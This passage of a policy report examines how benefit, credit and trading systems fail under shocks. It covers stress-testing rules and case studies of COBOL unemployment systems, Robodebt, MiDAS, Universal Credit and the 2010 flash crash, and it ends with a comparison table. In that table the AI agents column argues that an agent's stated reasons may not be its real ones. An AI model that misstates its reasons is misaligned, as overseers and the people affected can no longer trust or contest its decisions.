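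The stronger objection to relying on these rules is that they work firm by firm. The PRA's principles are addressed to banks, but in the first system-wide exercise, non-banks accounted for about £6.5 billion of the £7.5 billion of corporate bonds for sale. Even if every firm tested its own models well, each could choose a different scenario, and nobody could add up the results. A shared scenario, roughly what the MPs asked for, would fill this gap. The Bank could do this without a special law on AI, by asking firms to include their AI systems in an exercise it already knows how to run.

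International work has so far concentrated on good practice inside firms. The Financial Stability Board, a body of regulators from the G20 countries chaired by Bailey, opened a consultation on 10 June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. Seers reported that the board wanted tighter safeguards for AI agents because agents pose a distinct challenge to human oversight.

In their original guidance on model risk, issued in 2011 and known as SR 11-7, US bank supervisors told banks to check models in a variety of market conditions, including some outside ordinary expectations. This comes close to a stress test of the model itself. But the 2011 text defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. Credit scoring clearly fits this definition, but a chatbot that explains loan terms to a customer or an agent that decides which documents to request fits it poorly.

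### Testing duties for public agencies

A benefit office's duty to test its AI comes from general rules on government AI, because capital rules and market exercises don't apply to it. In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, in a way that reflects the results they expect in the real world. High-impact AI can include systems used to decide who gets access to important government benefits. Agencies also had to monitor these systems for unforeseen circumstances and changes in their data, and give people a way to appeal. These protections are useful in a shock, but the memorandum is addressed to federal agencies, and states run unemployment insurance.

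Under the EU's AI Act, systems that decide eligibility for essential public benefits are high-risk, as are most that score individuals' credit. Developers must test these systems against measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 15 also requires the systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising in their surroundings, and lists back-up plans as one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions. The EU has postponed these duties.

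British departments have guidance instead of a dedicated law. The government's 2025 *AI Playbook* advises them to watch for drift and have a robust testing process.

All three texts can be read either way on whether tests must cover crisis conditions. An agency could argue that it expects ordinary weeks, so a test on ordinary claims reflects the results it expects. A claimant's lawyer could reply that recessions are foreseeable and that benefit systems exist partly to deal with them. The agency could settle the matter by naming a crisis scenario in its test plan, such as five times the usual number of claims with twice the usual share of self-employed applicants.

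Testing one agency at a time would still miss problems at shared suppliers. For example, six state benefit agencies might use the same company to check identities. Each agency normally receives 10,000 claims a week, and 15% of applicants fail the automated check and need a video call. The company has staff for 15,000 calls a week.

| Situation | Video calls needed each week | People added to the queue each week |
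|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 9,000 | 0 |
| Claims rise fivefold in one state | 15,000 | 0 |
| Claims rise fivefold in all six | 45,000 | 30,000 |

Every agency that tested a surge only in its own state would conclude that the company could cope. Under the Bank's two-round method, the organiser would find the error when it compared the agencies' answers with the company's. In the second round, the agencies would plan again on the assumption that video calls were running weeks late. They might pay people before the check or open offices where people could show their documents in person. A supermarket chain could also take part. It would have to say how its ordering system would respond when sales dropped in the areas where benefits were late, and whether staff would keep shops there stocked for the day the money arrived.

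## Comparison with conventional systems under the same shocks

Conventional systems can fail silently, by continuing to produce wrong answers, as well as visibly, by stopping. Automated systems in Australia and Michigan made wrong accusations for years without stopping. US unemployment offices in spring 2020 are a fairly good example of the common claim that conventional systems fail visibly while learned systems fail silently. If that claim were true in general, queues and error messages would reveal most problems with conventional software, and only AI would need special checks.

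### COBOL and late unemployment payments

COBOL is a programming language from 1959 that every US state once used to run unemployment benefits. In 2020, 28 states still used it. When claims surged that March, many states' websites crashed, which sent more people to phone lines that were already busy. Some COBOL programmers came out of retirement to help, but there were too few of them.

Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, compared the two groups of states before and after the federal emergency declaration of 13 March 2020. He used records of credit and debit card spending and calculated:

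effect of old systems = change in spending in COBOL states − change in spending in other states

From March to December, spending fell by 4.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than in other states. Part of this gap arose because COBOL states leaned Democratic and their residents were more cautious about the virus. Adjusting for each state's Republican vote share in 2016 reduced the gap to 2.8 points. Further adjustments for factors such as poverty, education and infection rates left it between 2.4 and 2.8 points.

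Payment delays differed less than one might expect from the spending figures. The share of first payments that took more than 70 days rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than in other states. But this share exceeded 15% in both groups in each of the last six months of 2020, up from less than 2.5% before the pandemic. Newer software therefore prevented only a small part of the delay. Navarrete regards the 2.1 points as a lower limit because the data exclude the time people spent trying to file a claim.

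Even so, the spending effect looks too large. Navarrete cites research finding that the federal supplement of $600 a week raised total US spending by 2.7%. His own estimate of 2.8 points would mean that old software reduced spending in COBOL states by about as much as cancelling the whole supplement there would have. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because his includes knock-on effects on local businesses, but some of the 2.8 points probably reflects other differences between the states.

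The basic mechanism is plausible. Gelman, Orlando and Patki found in *The Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption* that people waiting for late unemployment benefits cut their spending by about half of the income they had lost. Navarrete estimates that old systems cost at least $40 billion in output. Extrapolating from one Wisconsin contract, he estimates that replacing them would have cost less than $500 million. Replacement would have been worthwhile even if the true loss were a tenth of his estimate.

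Parts of this failure were hard to see. Before the pandemic, COBOL states had a smaller share of very late payments than the others, so a test in ordinary conditions would have favoured the old systems. The official statistics also included late payments only after the state had made them. From March to May 2020 the recorded share of very late payments fell, because new claimants were receiving their first payments while the people who would wait longest had not yet been paid. The figures also left out anyone who gave up on a crashed website.

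Old software also limited what Congress could do. Many policymakers wanted to replace a larger share of each person's lost earnings, but reprogramming the state systems would have taken too long. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to benefits, and the median recipient received more than their lost earnings.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and tried to recover past overpayments of welfare benefits. Information Age describes its central rule, which took a person's yearly income from tax records and calculated:

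assumed fortnightly income = yearly income ÷ 26

If the result differed from the income the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt. The formula was fixed and written by people, not fitted to data.

The formula works for someone with a steady wage but can produce false debts when income varies. For example, a student might earn A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims a benefit and correctly reports no income. Her yearly income is A$16,900, so the formula assigns her A$650 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$250 in each of 13 fortnights and issues a debt of A$3,250, although she owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the inquiry into the scheme, made the same objection in The Conversation, citing students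 in particular because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices.

Each of these errors produced a letter, so they were not silent in the usual sense. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging while the scheme was running. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, almost three years before the government stopped relying on averaging alone. Better monitoring would have added little, because officials already had the evidence and carried on.

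Robodebt ended a few months before the pandemic. A recession would probably have made its errors more common, because people who lose their jobs partway through a year have the uneven income that its formula mishandled. A written rule can therefore become less accurate in a shock, as a fitted model can.

### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) started handling unemployment claims in 2013, well after the previous recession, which had nonetheless influenced its design. The University of Michigan (2024) explains that unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3% and that the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. Auditors also suspected that the agency had missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired private vendors to build a system that would check eligibility and catch fraud.

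MiDAS was probably rule-based, though the evidence is less direct than for Robodebt. The University of Michigan says vendors programmed it, and Michigan Capitol Confidential, reporting on a later audit, mentions "rules established in MiDAS". Neither source describes a model fitted to past cases.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from this review and does not hold for all the cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported that a review of about 28,000 other cases was reversing 47.5% of them. If that rate held for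 the whole second group, about 68% of the fraud findings in the two groups were wrong, which gives MiDAS a precision of about 32%. MiDAS faced neither a surge in claims nor organised attacks. California's fraud scores, which faced both, had a precision of at most 45%.

Reading the rules might not have revealed the problem. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a data-import fault, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed. Even a sensible rule would have produced false accusations with incomplete data. The system also ran for nearly two years without active human oversight.

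The agency had reason to think that MiDAS was working, because each false accusation looked like a detected fraud. Michigan Public reported that in August 2015 state officials still maintained that the system was saving money and rooting out fraud. By then the appeals system held plenty of contrary evidence. The backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases that April, according to FOX 17 (2016), and Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals upheld the finding of fraud. Many of the accused could not appeal in time because the agency had not notified them properly. In autumn 2015 the agency promised that employees would double-check the system's findings.

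MiDAS later went through a shock too. From January 2020 to December 2022, the agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed most of them, partly with rules in MiDAS. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of about 800,000 cases still open. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, but the figures do not show how many honest people were still waiting.

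### Universal Credit in spring 2020

Universal Credit, which also runs mostly on conventional software, kept paying people through a surge of similar size. Claims peaked at more than 550,000 in the week ending 26 March 2020, over nine times the usual level. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Statistics* (2020) show that 96% of new claims in April received full payment on time, up from 88% in March.

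Staff achieved this by changing the software and the checks. The Department for Work and Pensions' *UC Product Delivery since Covid update* (2020), a paper for the programme's board, reports 76 emergency software releases in March and April, up from six in January and February. Developers automated more of the payment process. The department asked for less evidence of identity, housing costs, children and health, and stopped requiring new claimants to come in before receiving an advance. It also moved 6,000 of its 8,000 compliance staff to other work, according to Civil Service World's *NAO sounds alarm over DWP's 'record high' fraud and error rates*.

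Overpayments then rose to a record level. The table gives the main official figures, mostly from the Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system for financial year ending 2021* (2021).

| Universal Credit | 2019–20 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | £18.4 billion | £38.2 billion |
| Share of spending overpaid | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Amount overpaid | £1.7 billion | £5.5 billion |
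| Share of cases overpaid | 23% | 24% |
| Share of cases underpaid | 7% | 12% |

The National Audit Office reports the department's estimate that the surge, the more complicated claims and the relaxed checks accounted for £3.8 billion of overpayments, which is the entire increase. Spending had doubled, so overpayments would have reached about £3.6 billion even at the old rate. The higher rate added only about £1.9 billion.

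The relaxed checks explain only part of that £1.9 billion. The proportion of claimants who were self-employed more than doubled, and fraud involving self-employed earnings rose from 0.9% to 3.6% of spending. This kind of change in the mix of claimants also harms fitted models. The department had also suspended a rule that assumed a minimum level of earnings for self-employed people, and it estimates that the overpayment rate would have been between 13.0% and 13.8% with the rule in place. The figures may also be inflated because the department counted people as fraudulent if they gave up their benefit rather than take part in a review. California made the same assumption about people who did not reply.

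The overpayments were not visible in day-to-day operations, where payments were going out on time. The department measured them through its annual review of a random sample of claims. It reviewed the Universal Credit sample between July and November 2020 and published the results in May 2021, more than a year after the surge. So errors in a conventional system can go unnoticed, and a random sample can find them, though slowly.

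Correcting the errors took much longer. On claims made at the height of the pandemic, overpayments were 28.4% of spending in 2020–21 and still 21% in 2022–23, according to the National Audit Office (2023). The Independent's *Around one million universal credit cases being checked for fraud* describes a later effort to re-examine about a million claims. Citizens Advice warned that people who failed to respond could have their payments stopped or changed (Rightsnet, 2021). According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2022), the department never identifies most overpayments and so cannot recover them.

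Britain thus made more wrong payments than the American states but fewer late ones. This was partly because British officials chose to pay first and check later, so better software alone does not explain the difference. In a shock, the people running a conventional system can often choose how it fails, in this case by accepting more wrong payments to avoid late ones.

### The flash crash of 2010

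On 6 May 2010, fixed trading programs together caused a market collapse that none of them was designed to produce. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares. According to its summary, reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), share indices that were already down more than 4% that day fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast.

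At 2:32pm a fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500 share index. As Mother Jones (2010) and TraderPlanet quote the findings, the program followed this rule regardless of price or time:

sales target = 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute

According to Financial Planning, the trader had picked the program from a menu, and such programs can also factor in price and time. Other firms' trading systems then paused because of the unusual volume. Each pause was a reasonable precaution, but together they took the buyers out of the market. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices over 60% away from those moments earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000.

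A volume rule is dangerous in a nervous market because the program's own sales generate trading that raises its next sales target, even though this extra trading doesn't show that the market can absorb more. Suppose, for illustration, that the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, that other business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute, and that nervous traders pass each contract the program sells among themselves, so that it changes hands ten times. The program sells 900 contracts in the first minute, which raises total volume to 19,000. It then sells 1,710 in the next minute and 2,439 in the one after, and its sales would eventually approach 9,000 a minute.

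Explanations for the crash still differ. US authorities later accused a trader, Navinder Sarao, of placing large sell orders that he never meant to carry out. The CFTC's complaint claimed that he "directly contributed" to the crash, according to a Nautilus article that put more weight on how complex and tightly linked modern markets are. In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) point to a breakdown in arbitrage, based on evidence they call suggestive. Arbitrage traders buy in one market and sell in another, which keeps prices in line. When they stop, a large seller can reach only the buyers in its own market.

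These explanations can all be partly true. The sell program could have started the fall, false orders could have thinned the market, and the loss of arbitrage could have kept buyers elsewhere from helping. The crash was obvious within minutes, but the official explanation took almost five months and did not settle what caused it. A test of the sell program alone would have shown that it worked as intended.

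### Failure modes compared

Conventional systems often stop when they are overloaded and keep running when a rule or its data are wrong, and learned systems can do the same. They differ more in how people find and repair errors. A lawyer could use a few payslips and a calculator to show that Robodebt's formula was wrong. An agency needs outcomes for many cases to show that a fitted fraud model is wrong, and usually needs recent outcomes to repair it. Written rules also stay the same until somebody edits them, whereas simulated Q-learning investors drifted into needless withdrawals as they kept learning.

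Direct comparisons of machine-learning and conventional systems on the same task are rare. At one Chinese lender, a machine-learning credit score held up better than conventional formulas after a sudden credit squeeze, so machine-learning systems do not always do worse.

In the table, entries marked "simulation" or "argument" are not based on records of a real system. Every entry for AI agents has one of these marks.

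| Failure mode | Conventional systems | Fitted models | AI agents | How soon people notice | Repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Websites crash and payments are late | Scores send more people to identity checks than staff can handle | Decisions wait for human approval (argument) | Within days, though official figures lag | More staff, fewer checks, more computing power | Navarrete; Department for Work and Pensions; California, where the scores may have followed written rules |
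| Silent error | Wrong debts and fraud findings | Lender refuses people who would have repaid (argument) | Costly orders in some runs but not others (simulation) | Recipients of a notice at once, managers after months or years | Random checks, refunds, withdrawal of the system | Information Age; Michigan Building Trades; proofs about lending; the beer game |
| Loss of validity | Checks miss the earnings of newly self-employed claimants | Stock and mortgage predictions get worse | Investors learn to withdraw needlessly (simulation) | Days in groceries, a year or more in benefits and loans | New checks, or refitting once outcomes arrive | Department for Work and Pensions; Instacart; mortgage replays; the fund game |
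| Herding | Trading programs deepen a fall in prices | Lenders with similar models withdraw together (argument) | Agents sell on the same false news (simulation) | Within minutes in markets, though causes take months to establish | Trading pauses; for agents, different fund rules (argument) | CFTC and SEC; market simulations |
| Supplier loss | Payments and deliveries stop | Staff must decide cases by hand (argument) | Agents cannot update files or take other actions (argument) | Usually within minutes | Restored service in hours to weeks, or a tested substitute | Records of cloud failures and cyberattacks |
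| Inability to explain or appeal | Poor notices leave people unable to appeal in time | People cannot tell which fact to dispute (argument) | Stated reasons may not be the real ones (argument) | When appeals succeed, if people know they can appeal | Clear notices, human review, reopened cases | Open Minds; FOX 17 |
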